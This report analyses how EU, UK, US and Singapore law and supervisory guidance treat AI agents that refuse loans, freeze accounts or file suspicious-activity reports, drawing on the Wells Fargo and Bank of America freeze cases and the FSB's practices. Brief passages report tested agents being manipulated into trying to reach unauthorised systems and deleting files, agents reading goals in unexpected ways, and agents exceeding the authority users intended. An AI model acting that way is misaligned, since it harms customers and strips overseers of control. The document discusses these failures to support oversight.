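| Agent recommends, clerk always agrees | Probably an automated decision, so the lender needs an exception and safeguards; review on request | Probably an automated decision; allowed with safeguards | Allowed; specific reasons |
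| Agent recommends, underwriter re-examines | Outside Article 22 if the underwriter really decides; explanation and review on request | Outside the rules on automated decisions | Allowed; reasons based on what the underwriter reviewed |
| Agent refuses alone | Needs an exception and safeguards; review on request | Allowed with safeguards | Allowed; specific reasons |

Paying the clerk does not make the refusal easier to justify under EU, UK or US law. In the EU and the UK, the lender should plan as if the agent had refused the loan alone. In the US, the lender could have let the agent refuse it without a clerk.

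Having an underwriter decide changes the legal position in the EU and the UK, and it helps the nurse in all three systems. The underwriter sees that the payslip covers two weeks and approves the loan, so the nurse doesn't need to exercise any rights. Under the other designs, the nurse gets a refusal. In the EU or the UK she can ask for a person to review it, and that person should find the mistake, but by then she may have lost the car.

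Review on request also helps only the applicants who ask for it. Suppose an agent wrongly proposes to refuse 100 applicants. If 20 of them contest the refusal and a reviewer corrects 18 of those cases, 82 people still go without a loan. If an underwriter instead checked every refusal before it was issued and caught only half of the mistakes, 50 people would go without. The legal right to a review can therefore protect fewer people than a mediocre check of every refusal, though reviews on request cost the lender much less.

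### Approvals, smaller offers and unfinished applications

The earlier design, in which an agent approves small loans alone but sends refusals to a person, avoids most of these problems. However, Article 22 has no exemption for decisions in the applicant's favour. An automatic approval that commits the lender to a contract has legal effects, so a lender in the EU should still identify an exception that covers it. The contract exception is easier to defend for these approvals, especially when the applicant wants an immediate answer, and few people will contest a loan they asked for.

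The credit directive creates a bigger risk for the lender. A lender may grant a loan only if the assessment indicates that the borrower is likely to meet her obligations. If the lender later finds that it did the assessment incorrectly, it cannot cancel the agreement or change it to her disadvantage, unless she knowingly withheld or falsified information. A lender whose agent misreads 200 payslips in the applicants' favour therefore has to honour all 200 loans.

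If the agent offers a much smaller loan instead of refusing, a US lender must still send an adverse action notice unless the applicant accepts the offer. In the EU, the SCHUFA judgment's broad reading of "decision" probably also covers such an offer if it significantly affects the applicant.

Regulation B limits how long an agent can keep asking for documents. Within 30 days of receiving an incomplete application, a US lender must either send an adverse action notice or tell the applicant in writing what is missing and give her a reasonable deadline. If she doesn't reply by that deadline, the lender has no further duty to notify her.

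## Whether the law requires a person to freeze an account

Feedzai, which sells fraud-prevention software, claims in *What Agentic AI Actually Changes in Fraud Prevention* (2026) that US regulators require banks to record "a named human" as the final decision-maker on each freeze or report. One might expect the law to insist on a human decision more firmly for freezes than for loans, because a freeze keeps customers from money they already own.

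Feedzai cites no source for this claim, though it footnotes several others in the article. It also sells the kind of audit trail that such a rule would require banks to keep. The claim could still be true, but it covers two decisions, freezing an account and filing a report, that fall under different laws. A freeze affects the customer immediately and falls mainly under consumer and payments law. The report is a suspicious activity report to the Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN). Filing it doesn't block the account, and a bank can do either without the other.

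A US regulator has expressly allowed software to file some reports without anyone investigating. The closest thing to Feedzai's rule on account freezes is in an order to one bank about one kind of card.

### Who decides whether to report a customer

FFIEC's *Assessing Compliance with BSA Regulatory Requirements* is part of the manual US bank examiners use to check compliance with the Bank Secrecy Act (BSA), the main US law against money laundering. Under the rules it summarises, a bank must generally report suspicious transactions that total $5,000 or more. The $4,800 transfer in the earlier example would therefore not need a report by itself, but a second attempt for the same amount would bring the total to $9,600.

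Under the manual, a bank's policies should indicate the "person(s) or departments" that decide whether to file, so a bank can name a department instead of a person. The report form has a field for a contact office, but not for the name of whoever made the decision. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, lists notifying the board of directors among the requirements in *Exemptions to Suspicious Activity Report Requirements* (2021). But management notifies the board about reports the bank has already filed, so this requirement doesn't make the directors responsible for the decision.

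Feedzai may have had the bank's BSA officer in mind. A reader of the American Bankers Association's journal asked what happens if a business unit thinks a suspicious activity report (SAR) is unnecessary and the BSA officer disagrees. *Who Makes the Final Decision about Filing a SAR?* (Callaway, Kruhm and Castaneda, 2021) answers that the officer decides, because the officer must be able to act with authority and independence. US law requires banks to have a BSA officer, and Mondaq's *Modernizing BSA/AML Compliance* notes that Congress also provided for the compliance officer to be based in the US.

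That answer prevents a manager who wants to keep a profitable customer from overruling the officer, but it doesn't settle whether the officer must consider every report personally. An officer could approve a policy under which software files certain reports, while remaining responsible for it.

### Reports that software can file

In 2019, a bank proposed automating its reports on structuring, where customers split up cash to avoid the separate report due on totals over $10,000 a day. Software would spot the pattern, fill in the form and write the account of the case. The OCC, a bank regulator, concluded in *Interpretive Letter #1166* (2019) that its rules permit a bank to file a structuring report "based solely on an alert", without a manual investigation.

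The permission required the bank to send a case to staff if it had reported the customer before, if another kind of alert appeared, or if the customer had wired money to or from certain high-risk countries around the same time. Staff also had to investigate if a new alert followed within 90 days or the police asked for the underlying data. They would check a sample of the filed reports and correct any that were incomplete.

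The OCC reasoned that structuring takes little judgement to recognise. If a customer deposits $9,500 in cash on three consecutive days, the amounts and dates alone may give the bank a reason to suspect structuring. A retired teacher who suddenly receives $30,000 from abroad is a harder case, because she may have sold a holiday flat. For transactions that seem out of character, a bank must file a report only if it knows of no reasonable explanation "after examining the available facts", and the OCC thought this might require a manual review.

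An AI agent could look for that explanation by reading the teacher's messages to the bank, finding the contract for the sale and comparing the sums. The rule doesn't require a person to examine the facts, but the OCC accepted automation because structuring needed so little examination. A bank therefore can't rely on the letter to let an agent decide harder cases alone.

Even for structuring, the OCC addressed only its own rules, not FinCEN's, and it did not decide whether automated reports would have the usual protection against lawsuits. It also refused to exempt the bank from findings and penalties during the pilot.

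The letter was still in effect in October 2025, when FinCEN and the federal bank supervisors issued joint guidance. FinCEN's *Frequently Asked Questions Regarding Suspicious Activity Reporting Requirements* (2025) states in a footnote that nothing in its answer on structuring should be read to conflict with the letter. The same answer says that transactions close to $10,000 aren't enough by themselves to require a report. The guidance also contradicts Feedzai on documentation, at least when a bank decides not to file a report. FinCEN has encouraged banks to record such decisions but doesn't require them to.

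British law comes closer to Feedzai's description. Under the Money Laundering Regulations 2017, a bank appoints an individual as its nominated officer. When an employee reports a suspicion, an agent could prepare the file, but the regulations require the officer to consider the suspicion and determine whether there are grounds to suspect money laundering.

### What the bank can tell a frozen customer

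A US bank must keep a suspicious activity report secret from the customer it concerns, but it can discuss a freeze with that customer. *Banks Can Discuss Fraud Without Disclosing SARs* (Jarvis, 2026) reports that FinCEN and other regulators said on 2 September 2026 that banks can discuss possible underlying fraud with customers they have reported, as long as they don't reveal the report.

In the $4,800 example, an employee can therefore tell the customer that the bank froze her account because somebody may have stolen her login. The employee can ask whether she ordered the transfer and explain how to prove her identity, but can't tell her that the bank has also reported the case.

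Suppose a customer messaging an AI agent asks, "Have you reported me to the government?" An agent that has read the whole file might truthfully answer yes, which would break the law. If it answered no whenever there was no report and refused to answer otherwise, customers could work out that a refusal meant they had been reported. It is safer to give the agent no access to records of reports, so that it responds the same way to everyone.

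Federal law also protects a bank from civil liability for making a report and for not telling the customer about it. The FFIEC manual's description of this protection covers disclosure to the authorities but doesn't mention freezing the account, so a bank shouldn't count on the protection to excuse a wrongful freeze.

### Blocks and automated decisions in the EU

The EU's AI Act will require human oversight of AI used for credit, but it makes an exception for fraud detection. According to Feedzai, the European Commission's draft guidance of May 2026 confirms that the exception applies when fraud detection is a system's primary purpose, and treats an agentic system as a whole rather than agent by agent.

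The exception matters most for fraud in loan applications, because an agent that watches payments doesn't assess creditworthiness. A lender's agent might check payslips for forgery and also work out whether the applicant can afford the loan. The lender can't safely assume that the exception covers the agent just because one of its tasks is to find fraud.

The EU's second Payment Services Directive regulates blocks more directly. It lets a bank block a card or another means of ordering payments if the customer's contract allows this and the bank has an objective reason, such as suspected fraud. The bank must tell the customer about the block and the reasons for it, beforehand if possible and otherwise immediately afterwards, unless this would compromise security or break another law. Once the reasons no longer exist, the bank must lift the block or replace the card.

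These duties apply whether an employee or a machine placed the block. An agent could easily meet the duty to notify, since it can message the customer within a second of blocking a card, even at night. Lifting the block on time is harder, because a person or a system has to notice that the reasons for it no longer apply. A bank could schedule a new check a few hours after each block.

If the bank refuses a single payment instead of freezing the account, it must notify the customer and, where possible, give the reasons and explain how to correct a factual mistake. EU legislators reached a provisional deal in November 2025 on a regulation to replace these rules, so banks designing agents now should also consult the new text.

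Under data-protection law, it matters whether a person or an AI agent froze the account. Article 22 of the GDPR, which restricts fully automated loan refusals, can also apply to a freeze if the effect on the customer is serious enough. The EU's data protection authorities consider, among other things, whether a decision has a prolonged effect. Article 22 probably covers a freeze that stops someone paying the rent, but not a 20-minute hold on one purchase.

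The GDPR's preamble mentions fraud prevention as a purpose for which EU or national law may authorise automated decisions. A bank still has to find a law that authorises the freeze, or rely on another exception. As with loans, Article 22 probably still applies if an analyst approves every proposed freeze without examining it.

### Four business days in the UK

Since 30 October 2024, British banks have been able to delay a sterling payment within the UK beyond the usual time limit if they have reasonable grounds to suspect that someone has tricked the customer into paying. The bank must establish those grounds by the end of the business day after it receives the order, and may delay the payment until the end of the fourth business day.

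Suppose a customer orders a £9,000 transfer on a Friday afternoon, after a caller posing as a police officer tells her to move her savings. If there are no public holidays, the bank has until the end of Monday to establish grounds for suspecting fraud and until the end of Thursday to decide whether to make the payment. A legitimate payment to a builder could also be six days late if the bank wrongly suspected fraud.

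The bank may delay the payment only as long as it needs to contact the customer or somebody else, such as the police, and decide whether to go ahead. A backlog alone doesn't entitle it to use the full period. By the end of the business day after it receives the order, it must tell the customer about the delay, the reasons and anything it needs from her, unless doing so would be unlawful. It is liable for any interest or charges that the delay causes her.

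An agent could place the hold, write to the customer and collect her answers, because these duties fall on the bank and not on a particular employee. But if the agent held the payment on Friday and did nothing until Thursday, the bank would be in breach, whether or not the payment was fraudulent.

A British customer can lose access for much longer if the bank suspects that her account contains the proceeds of crime. The bank may then ask the National Crime Agency for consent before it moves the money. The agency has seven working days to respond. If it refuses, the bank may have to wait another 31 days, and a court can extend that period. The bank may be unable to explain the delay without committing the offence of tipping off. Because a wrong suspicion can do far more harm than a wrongful four-day hold, the nominated officer has good reason to examine an agent's work closely.

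### Deposits and disputed payments in the US

Two US regulations set deadlines that matter when a bank suspects fraud, though neither is a general rule on account freezes. One of them, Regulation CC, governs how soon customers can use deposited money. A bank may hold a cheque longer than usual if the facts would give a reasonable person a well-founded belief that the cheque will not be paid. For most cheques, the regulation treats up to five extra business days as reasonable. The bank must tell the customer in writing why it is holding the cheque and when the money will be available.

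The reasonable person in this test is a legal standard, so the test does not require an employee to look at the cheque. Software could meet the standard by matching the cheque number with one reported stolen. An employee's mere dislike of how the customer looks would not be enough.

Regulation E applies when a customer tells the bank that an electronic payment was unauthorised. According to the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's *Consent Order* (2022) against Bank of America, the bank normally has ten business days to investigate and report the result. It can take up to 45 calendar days if it provisionally credits the disputed amount within those ten business days, and up to 90 in some cases, such as purchases with a debit card. If a thief took the $4,800 and the bank needed six weeks to investigate, the customer would provisionally have the money back within the first ten business days.

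The ban on unfair practices is broader and has no fixed deadline. A practice is unfair if it causes substantial injury that consumers can't reasonably avoid and that isn't outweighed by benefits to consumers or competition. The last condition resembles the earlier comparison between the harm from a wrongful freeze and the loss from fraud, so a bank can defend a freeze by showing that it prevented more harm than it caused. That is hard to show if holding one payment would have protected the money just as well.

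### Two banks that froze too much

The CFPB applied the ban to frozen accounts in two cases in 2022. The figures below come from the order against Bank of America and the CFPB's *Consent Order* (2022) against Wells Fargo. Both banks agreed to the orders but admitted only the facts that gave the bureau jurisdiction. Neither case involved an AI agent.

| | Wells Fargo | Bank of America |
|---|---|---|
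| Period | 2011 to October 2016 | September 2020 to June 2021 |
| What the software looked for | Suspect deposits | Any of three signs of fraud in a customer's claim of an unauthorised payment |
| What the bank froze | The whole account and the customer's other accounts | Prepaid cards carrying unemployment benefits |
| Time without access | At least two weeks on average | Weeks, in some cases months |
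| Scale | More than 1 million customers | About 188,000 claims from affected customers |
| Rule for the future | Use a lesser restraint where reasonable and sufficient | No freezing of these cards solely on an automated filter's results |

The Wells Fargo case is weaker evidence against automation than the CFPB's press release suggests. The press release blamed the freezes on "a faulty automated filter's determination", but the order describes a system that flagged accounts "for employee review" and doesn't call that system faulty. The order says that the bank's belief that a deposit was fraudulent rested largely on the system, but doesn't explain how carefully employees checked the flags. The CFPB found the practice unfair even though employees were part of the process.

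The order is mainly about how much money the bank locked up. Suppose a customer has $6,000 in wages in her account and deposits a suspicious cheque for $2,000. A hold on the cheque leaves her the $6,000, but Wells Fargo's typical practice would have blocked that too. Customers generally got their money back only when the bank closed their accounts. The order required Wells Fargo to hold the individual deposit, or use another restraint short of a full freeze, whenever this was reasonable and would prevent further fraud. The bank could still block all withdrawals where appropriate.

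Wells Fargo was paying more than $160 million to customers affected by the freezes, and the order set a minimum of $150 for each customer or group of joint owners. That minimum is small for someone who missed a rent payment. The $1.7 billion penalty in the same order also covered serious failures in car loans and mortgages, so it is a poor measure of the cost of wrongful freezes. Wells Fargo (2025) announced in January 2025 that the order had terminated, but the ban on unfair practices still applies to Wells Fargo and other banks.

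Bank of America issued benefit cards for 12 US states, and claims of unauthorised payments surged during the pandemic. Until September 2020, the bank's investigations could include comparing the location of a payment with the customer's home and habits, looking at cash-machine footage, and contacting the customer. It then introduced the filter, which rejected any claim that matched at least one of the three signs, and the bank froze the card without further investigation.

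An internal presentation at the bank that month acknowledged that establishing fraud would require a detailed review of individual accounts, "which given the volume, is unmanageable". Supporters of autonomous agents make the same argument about volume, but the CFPB did not accept it as a reason to skip the investigation. It found the freezes in California unfair and the bank's investigations unreasonable. It also found that the bank had abusively taken back credits on more than 11,000 Californian claims that it had already investigated and paid.

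Customers then found it very hard to undo the mistake. In California, the letters rejecting claims didn't mention the freeze, and some cardholders never received a notice of it. For months, the bank generally required cardholders to prove their identity again through the state employment agency, which in August 2020 was resolving only 1% of calls. The bank made exceptions for people whose complaints reached its executives through a politician, a lawyer or the press. Some people with frozen cards faced eviction or lost their cars.

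In March 2021 the bank switched from freezing these accounts to blocking the cards. Customers still couldn't pay with a blocked card, but they could prove their identity directly to the bank, which then lifted the block. The change made mistakes easier to reverse but no less common, because the filter kept rejecting claims in the same way until June.

The bureau imposed a $100 million penalty on the bank and ordered it to pay compensation. The bureau's order also required the bank to consider all relevant information about a claim, provide adequate staff and let Californian cardholders verify their identity with the bank itself, including at branches. The OCC separately fined the bank $125 million, according to JD Supra.

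The ban on freezing these cards "solely" because of an automated filter is the closest of these rules to the one Feedzai describes. It applies to one bank's benefit cards, and it requires something more than the filter's result but doesn't say that a person must supply it. An agent that compared locations, examined the cash-machine footage and contacted the customer would be doing what the bank's own investigations had done before the filter. But a regulator might see the agent as a more elaborate filter, especially if the same three signs decided the outcome. A bank under such an order would be safer having an employee decide.

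### When it matters who placed the freeze

Suppose two banks each freeze an account after the $4,800 transfer, which the customer did order. At one bank, an analyst glances at an agent's proposal and approves it. Nobody tells the customer, and it takes her nine days to reach someone who can help. At the other, the agent freezes the account by itself and immediately sends her a message with a phone number. She calls, and an employee confirms the payment and lifts the freeze 25 minutes after it began.

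In the US, the bank that used an analyst would be in more trouble under the ban on unfair practices. It did more harm and gave the customer no reasonable way to avoid it, and the analyst's approval wouldn't change either fact. In the EU, that bank would also have broken the duty to notify her if the freeze blocked her card or online banking. The other bank could still be asked why its agent froze the account instead of holding the transfer, but its customer lost much less.

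Under data-protection law, the bank that let its agent act has more to justify if the freeze is serious enough to count as an automated decision. In the UK, it would need the same safeguards as for an automated loan refusal, which its message and phone line already largely provide. In the EU, it would also need an exception. It could argue that its contract includes keeping the customer's money safe, and that the freeze was necessary to do this because no analyst was on duty at 11.40 at night. That argument would be much weaker at eleven in the morning, when analysts were available to review the case.

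## What financial supervisors expect of agents that act

A financial supervisor can fault a bank for giving an agent too much freedom even if no law requires a person to approve the agent's actions. Its examiners inspect the bank's controls and can demand changes. Most of what supervisors have published about agents is guidance. A bank that departs from this guidance isn't automatically breaking the law, but the guidance indicates what examiners are likely to ask. Supervisors mostly want people involved in an agent's riskier actions and let each bank decide which actions those are.

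### The Financial Stability Board's final practices

The Financial Stability Board (FSB) published the final version of its *Sound Practices for Responsible Adoption of Artificial Intelligence* on 15 October 2026. DIGIT's *12 Steps to Safer AI Adoption in Financial Services* (2026) lists the 12 practices. Four concern governance across the whole institution, and eight concern the management of each AI system from selection onwards. Under the practice on human oversight, institutions should supervise a system in proportion to its risks, complexity and autonomy. Under other practices, they should assess a system's risks before deployment and throughout its use, and make clear who is responsible for it.

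The practices are voluntary. The Financial Stability Board has no power to bind banks, and it described its June draft as a "menu" for all types of financial institution. It also warned that adopting the practices would not excuse an institution from complying with local law. A European lender could therefore follow all 12 practices and still breach the GDPR by letting an agent refuse loans without a valid exception.

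The FSB also tells institutions to consider the risks of not adopting AI, including a reduced ability to detect and manage cyber threats, according to PYMNTS's account of the final report. The FSB made a similar point about fraud in the draft. A bank that keeps agents out of its fraud department would have to consider what it fails to catch as a result.

The practices are also meant to be applied in proportion, so a large bank that uses AI in critical functions may need stronger safeguards than a small lender that uses it for minor tasks. This makes sense for financial stability, the FSB's main concern, because a failure at a large bank can spread to others. But a frozen account can leave a customer unable to pay the rent, whatever the size of the bank. In the draft, the FSB also told institutions to consider the impact of each use, so a small lender shouldn't use its size as a reason to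 check refusals less carefully.

### What changed between June and October

CNA's *Global financial watchdog calls for more human oversight of agentic AI*, a Reuters report, says the FSB strengthened its recommendations on agents because of the feedback it received, growing interest among financial institutions and the distinct risks involved. TechCentral's *FSB urges banks to rein in AI agents* (2026) describes the earlier version. The main differences are these:

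| Subject | June draft | Final report |
|---|---|---|
| Approval before an agent acts | Human approval for high-risk actions, such as transactions above certain thresholds | Clear, risk-based triggers for when an agent must seek human approval |
| Intensity of oversight | Appropriate to the use's materiality, risk, autonomy, complexity and explainability | More intensive human oversight is critical in higher-risk uses |
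| Comparison with staff | Firms can consider treating agents as "synthetic employees" | Comparison removed; firms should recognise that agents don't reason like humans |

An approval trigger based on risk suits freezes and refusals better than one based on transaction size. If a bank requires approval only for transactions above $10,000, an agent could freeze an account containing $900 without approval, even if the customer needs that money for rent. It could also refuse the nurse's loan, because a refusal moves no money. A risk-based trigger could require approval whenever an agent would block a customer's access to her whole account or refuse her credit.

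The EU's AI Act classes creditworthiness assessment as "high-risk" but exempts fraud detection. The FSB's practices use "higher-risk" in a different sense, so a bank can't conclude from that exemption that the FSB would regard an agent that can freeze accounts as low-risk. The bank has to assess what the agent can do to customers.

The advice on "synthetic employees" suggested that firms adapt their human resources controls to agents. Some of those controls transfer well. A bank gives a new fraud analyst a job description, limited access and a supervisor, and removes the access when the analyst leaves. It should do the same for an agent, whether or not it calls the agent an employee.

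A bank cannot rely on an agent, as it would on an employee, to understand what an instruction leaves unsaid. If a manager tells an analyst to reduce fraud losses, the analyst knows not to freeze every account that receives an unusual payment. An agent given the same goal might freeze them all, because that would reduce fraud losses. According to CNA, the final report warns that agents "may interpret pre-defined goals in unexpected ways". A bank therefore has to state the limits it would normally leave to an employee's common sense, and enforce them through the agent's permissions.

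Managers can also misjudge an agent if they generalise from a few good results, as they might when judging a person. An analyst who handles 50 difficult cases well can probably handle an easy one, but an agent that does the same may still misread a payslip because the columns are in a different order. If the bank runs 200 copies of the agent, all of them may make that mistake on the same morning, whereas 200 analysts probably wouldn't.

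One of the FSB's case studies shows why it wants firm boundaries. According to DIGIT, a large life insurer found in testing that people could manipulate its agents into trying to reach systems they weren't authorised to use, and one agent tried to delete data files. These tests don't show how often agents cause damage in normal use, but a bank that checked only the accuracy of its agents' summaries would have missed the problem.

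### Why people can't watch everything an agent does

The FSB wants more human oversight of risky uses, but it also recognises that people can review only so much at scale. According to The Asian Banker, this limit shaped the oversight recommendations in the FSB's June draft, where it pointed banks towards using AI to monitor AI. TechCentral reports that the FSB also warned in the draft that agents could depart from a firm's intentions without staff noticing or being able to intervene quickly.

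The bank in the earlier example has 115,900 flagged payments a day. If an agent takes 12 steps on each case, such as looking up a recipient or opening a document, it takes almost 1.4 million steps a day, or about 16 a second. An employee monitoring these steps on a screen couldn't read them all, let alone judge whether each was sensible.

Software can examine every step and alert an employee to the unusual ones, but staff have to deal with its false alerts. The bank can reduce that work by making the software less sensitive, but it will then miss more of the agent's mistakes.

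Monitoring also can't replace approval for actions that do serious harm immediately. Suppose an agent starts freezing one account per second because of a corrupted data file. The monitoring system takes a minute to raise the alarm, and an employee needs another ten minutes to understand the alarm and switch the agent off. By then the agent has frozen 660 accounts. Requiring an analyst to approve each freeze would have prevented even the first one, if the analyst noticed the problem. An automatic cap on freezes per hour would have limited the damage even if nobody noticed.

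A bank can most easily follow the final report's call for more intensive oversight by concentrating its staff on a small number of serious actions. TechInformed's *FSB calls for tighter controls on agentic AI in finance* lists approval or dual authorisation above thresholds, limits on agents' access to payment systems, and audit trails among the draft's controls. Dual authorisation applies the older maker-checker rule to an agent's work.

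The FSB also lists the loss of staff skills among the risks of AI, according to DIGIT. This is a particular problem for a bank that relies on staff to approve an agent's actions. An analyst who has spent years investigating fraud can tell when an agent's account of a case leaves something out. If agents do all the investigating, her successor may never learn to spot such gaps. The bank could have new analysts investigate some cases without the agent, although this gives up some of the time the agent saves.

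### What the industry wanted

The American Bankers Association and the Institute of International Finance generally supported the non-prescriptive approach of the FSB's draft and suggested changes to definitions, case studies and some practices, according to GRIP's *Industry bodies broadly approve of FSB responsible AI adoption proposals*. The Global Financial Markets Association, which represents large banks and other capital-markets firms, also broadly agreed. In its July letter, it asked the FSB to keep to principles and not turn them into detailed rules (GFMA, 2026).

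There is a good argument for principles over detailed rules. A threshold of $10,000 might be sensible for retail customers' transfers but would send nearly every payment by a large company to a person. Detailed rules could also become outdated while supervisors were still negotiating them. But these associations' members would bear the cost of stricter rules, and a principle gives little protection if a bank interprets it loosely. A bank could require approval only for transfers above $1 million, call the threshold risk-based, and let its agent handle almost all retail customers' payments without human approval.

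Better Markets had asked for a presumption against full autonomy, under which a bank would have to justify letting an agent act without approval. Under the FSB's approach, the bank has to identify the risks that call for approval. Both approaches might lead to the same list of actions that need approval, but they could treat actions nobody has assessed differently. The presumption would send those actions to a person, while an agent that follows a list of triggers for approval might carry them out if no trigger applies, unless the bank blocks all unassessed actions.

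The final version of the FSB's sound practices remains voluntary. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *FinTech Global FS Regulatory Round-up* (2026) describes it as a toolkit that institutions can tailor to their own risks and build into existing controls. Skadden's *The FSB's Sound Practices for Responsible AI Adoption* (2026), which discusses the draft, predicts that the practices will influence supervisors even though they set no new standard. It advises institutions to compare their own controls with the practices and keep a central inventory of their AI. For agents, an inventory is most useful if it lists what each one can change as well as what it is for, because a bank can't set an approval trigger for account freezes if it doesn't know the agent can make them.

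### US bank guidance leaves agents out

US bank supervisors revised their guidance in April 2026 on model risk, the danger that a bank relies on a model that is wrong or uses a sound model for the wrong purpose. The Federal Reserve issued the revision as SR 26-2, and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC) issued it as Bulletin 2026-13. The revised guidance does not cover generative or agentic AI.

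When a fraud system combines a scoring model with an agent, the exclusion leaves the bank with less specific guidance on the agent, which takes the action that affects the customer, than on the model. The guidance covers a conventional model that gives the $4,800 transfer a score of 870, but it doesn't cover the agent that reads the score, looks through the account history and decides to freeze the account.

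The exclusion doesn't forbid banks to use agents, but other rules still limit how they use them. The federal banking agencies' safety and soundness standards require internal controls that suit a bank's size and the risks of its activities, including clear lines of authority. If a bank falls short, its supervisor can require a plan to correct the problem and enforce that plan. Under the agencies' 2023 guidance on third parties, a bank remains responsible for work it gives to a vendor, including work done by an agent it buys. The consumer laws on loan refusals, disputed payments and unfair practices apply whatever technology the bank uses.

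Under these general requirements, a person doesn't have to approve each freeze or refusal. An examiner could still ask why an untested agent was able to freeze accounts, or who would notice if it froze too many. The bank would do well to test the agent much as it tests its models, even though SR 26-2 doesn't call for this. Under rules they adopted in 2021, the agencies don't take enforcement action solely because a bank departs from guidance, so even guidance that covered agents would not have had the force of law.

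Bank supervisors' guidance doesn't directly cover an online lender without a bank charter. If a bank issues the lender's loans, the bank has to manage the risk as it would with any other third party. Otherwise, the lender answers mainly to consumer protection authorities and state regulators.

The US has nevertheless helped produce more specific international advice on agents. GFMA addressed its letter on the FSB's draft to Michelle Bowman as chair of the committee responsible for supervisory cooperation, and she is also the Federal Reserve's vice chair for supervision. A US bank could reasonably use the FSB's practices as a benchmark for its agents until its own supervisors publish one, although Bowman's role doesn't make those practices US policy.

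### A warning to brokers, and a rule that requires a person

The 2026 oversight report from FINRA, the US brokerage industry's self-regulator, identifies agents that act without human validation and approval as a risk. It also warns that agents may exceed the authority their users intended to give them, and that their many steps can make an outcome hard to trace. It suggests that firms consider where to have a person oversee an agent, how to track what the agent does and how to restrict it.

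The report creates no new legal duties. FINRA oversees broker-dealers, not lenders, so it can't require a bank's loan department to have a person approve refusals. The report's warning is still relevant to financial groups that hold a customer's savings at a bank and her investments at a brokerage, especially if the same fraud agent monitors both.

FINRA's binding Rule 2165 is stricter than its advice on AI. The rule lets a broker-dealer place a temporary hold on a transaction or withdrawal if it reasonably believes that someone is financially exploiting a customer who is 65 or older, or an adult customer who can't protect her own interests because of an impairment. The firm's written procedures must identify by title the people who may place, end or extend a hold, and those people must work in a supervisory, compliance or legal role.

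An agent could therefore detect that a 79-year-old customer is selling all her shares to pay a new acquaintance and recommend a hold, but under this rule an authorised employee has to place it. This requirement is much closer to the "named human" that Feedzai described than anything in the general US rules on bank accounts, although the firm only has to list job titles. The rule, which was not written for AI agents, protects vulnerable customers from exploitation and ensures that someone with suitable responsibilities makes any decision to keep them from their money.

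The first hold can last up to 15 business days, so a wrongful one is serious. The rule may be easier to apply to a sale of shares than to an instant bank transfer, since the firm usually has more time before the money leaves. A bank considering a similar rule for its own agents could let an agent place a short hold while an employee reads the case, but require the employee's approval for a long one.

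### Singapore's proposed guidelines

The Monetary Authority of Singapore (MAS) proposed guidelines on AI risk management in November 2025. They would apply to all financial institutions that MAS regulates and cover AI agents as well as older kinds of AI. Institutions would have 12 months to adjust after MAS issued the final version. A bank in Singapore should check whether MAS has done so before treating the wording as settled.

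MAS guidelines are not legally binding, and departing from them is not an offence. But MAS can consider an institution's compliance when it assesses that institution's risk. This gives banks a stronger reason to follow the guidelines than to follow SAFR, the voluntary framework for checking an agent's actions before they take effect.

Under the proposal, an institution would keep an inventory of its AI and assess each use by its impact, its complexity and how much the institution relies on it. Reliance is the most relevant factor when comparing recommending with executing. Suppose two banks use the same model to investigate the same alerts, but the first lets it only recommend freezes and the second lets it place them. The impact of a wrongful freeze and the complexity of the model are the same, but the second bank relies more on the model because no analyst has to agree before the model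 acts, so that bank should apply stronger controls.

If the first bank's analysts stop examining the recommendations, that bank relies on the model almost as much as the second bank does, and its assessment should change. The guidelines would call for human oversight in proportion to the risk, but would not require a person to approve every freeze or refused loan.

The FSB's practices resemble this approach, and MAS influenced both. Ho Hern Shin, a deputy managing director of MAS, led the FSB's work on AI. In a June press release (FSB, 2026), she said the practices were meant to help institutions adopt AI responsibly while the technology was changing rapidly. Rapid change is a reason for supervisors to avoid fixed thresholds, but it also means a bank has to revisit its own thresholds.

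### The UK holds a senior manager responsible

Alexander (2026), in *Regulators question human-in-the-loop as AI governance tool*, reports that executives at the Bank of England and the FSB suggested that keeping overall accountability for an agent matters more than having a "human in the loop". The term usually means a person who takes part in each decision.

The UK already has binding rules on personal accountability. Under the Senior Managers and Certification Regime, banks and consumer lenders must give specified responsibilities to named senior managers whom the regulators have approved. When a firm breaks a rule in a senior manager's area, the regulators can take action against her personally if she didn't take the steps reasonably expected of someone in her position.

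This resembles the named senior person that Better Markets wants in the US. The manager doesn't have to approve freezes herself. If a fraud agent wrongly froze 3,000 accounts over a weekend, the regulators might ask whether she had made sure that staff tested the agent, capped the number of freezes and arranged for someone to be on call. She could be in a weaker position if she had employed a clerk to approve each freeze but never checked the clerk's work than if she had let the agent place short holds and had staff examine a sample every day.

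The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which supervises how firms treat their customers, has said it intends to rely on its existing rules rather than write separate ones for AI. These include the Consumer Duty, which requires firms to act to deliver good outcomes for retail customers. A bank would struggle to meet that duty if its agent froze accounts quickly but customers had to wait days to reach someone who could lift a freeze.

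The Bank of England's 2023 principles on model risk apply to larger banks, specifically those with permission to use their own models to calculate capital requirements. The Bank expects a senior manager at each to be responsible for managing model risk. Unlike the revised US guidance, the principles contain no general exclusion for agentic AI, so a British bank should consider whether an agent, or part of one, counts as a model under them.

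A manager who knows she is responsible for an AI agent that freezes accounts may still not know whether regulators would consider it reasonable to check a daily sample of 50 freezes, or would expect her staff to approve all of them. In January 2026, Parliament's Treasury Committee asked the FCA to publish guidance by the end of the year on how consumer protection rules apply to AI and how much assurance it expects from senior managers.

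### Where the guidance agrees, and what the bank has to decide

The table compares the main texts. It leaves out rules for particular situations, such as FINRA's rules on exploited customers and the UK's requirement that a nominated officer consider suspicions of money laundering.

| Text | Whom it covers | Legal force | Approval before an agent acts |
|---|---|---|---|
| FSB's final practices | All types of financial institution | Voluntary | Required at risk-based triggers that the institution sets |
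| SR 26-2 and OCC Bulletin 2026-13 | US banks | Non-binding guidance | Not addressed, because agents are out of scope |
| FINRA's 2026 oversight report | US broker-dealers | No new duties | The firm should consider where a person needs to be involved |
| MAS guidelines, as proposed | Financial institutions in Singapore | Not law, but can affect MAS's assessment | Human oversight in proportion to risk |
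| UK senior managers regime | UK banks, consumer lenders and other financial firms | Binding | No general requirement; the senior manager must take reasonable steps |

The texts that address agents all say that some actions need more human involvement than others. They also say that the institution remains responsible, so a bank can't blame the agent or its vendor. But two banks could follow the same advice and still disagree about a freeze at 11.40 at night. One might require approval because the customer could miss her rent, while the other might let the agent act because a thief could still be logged in.

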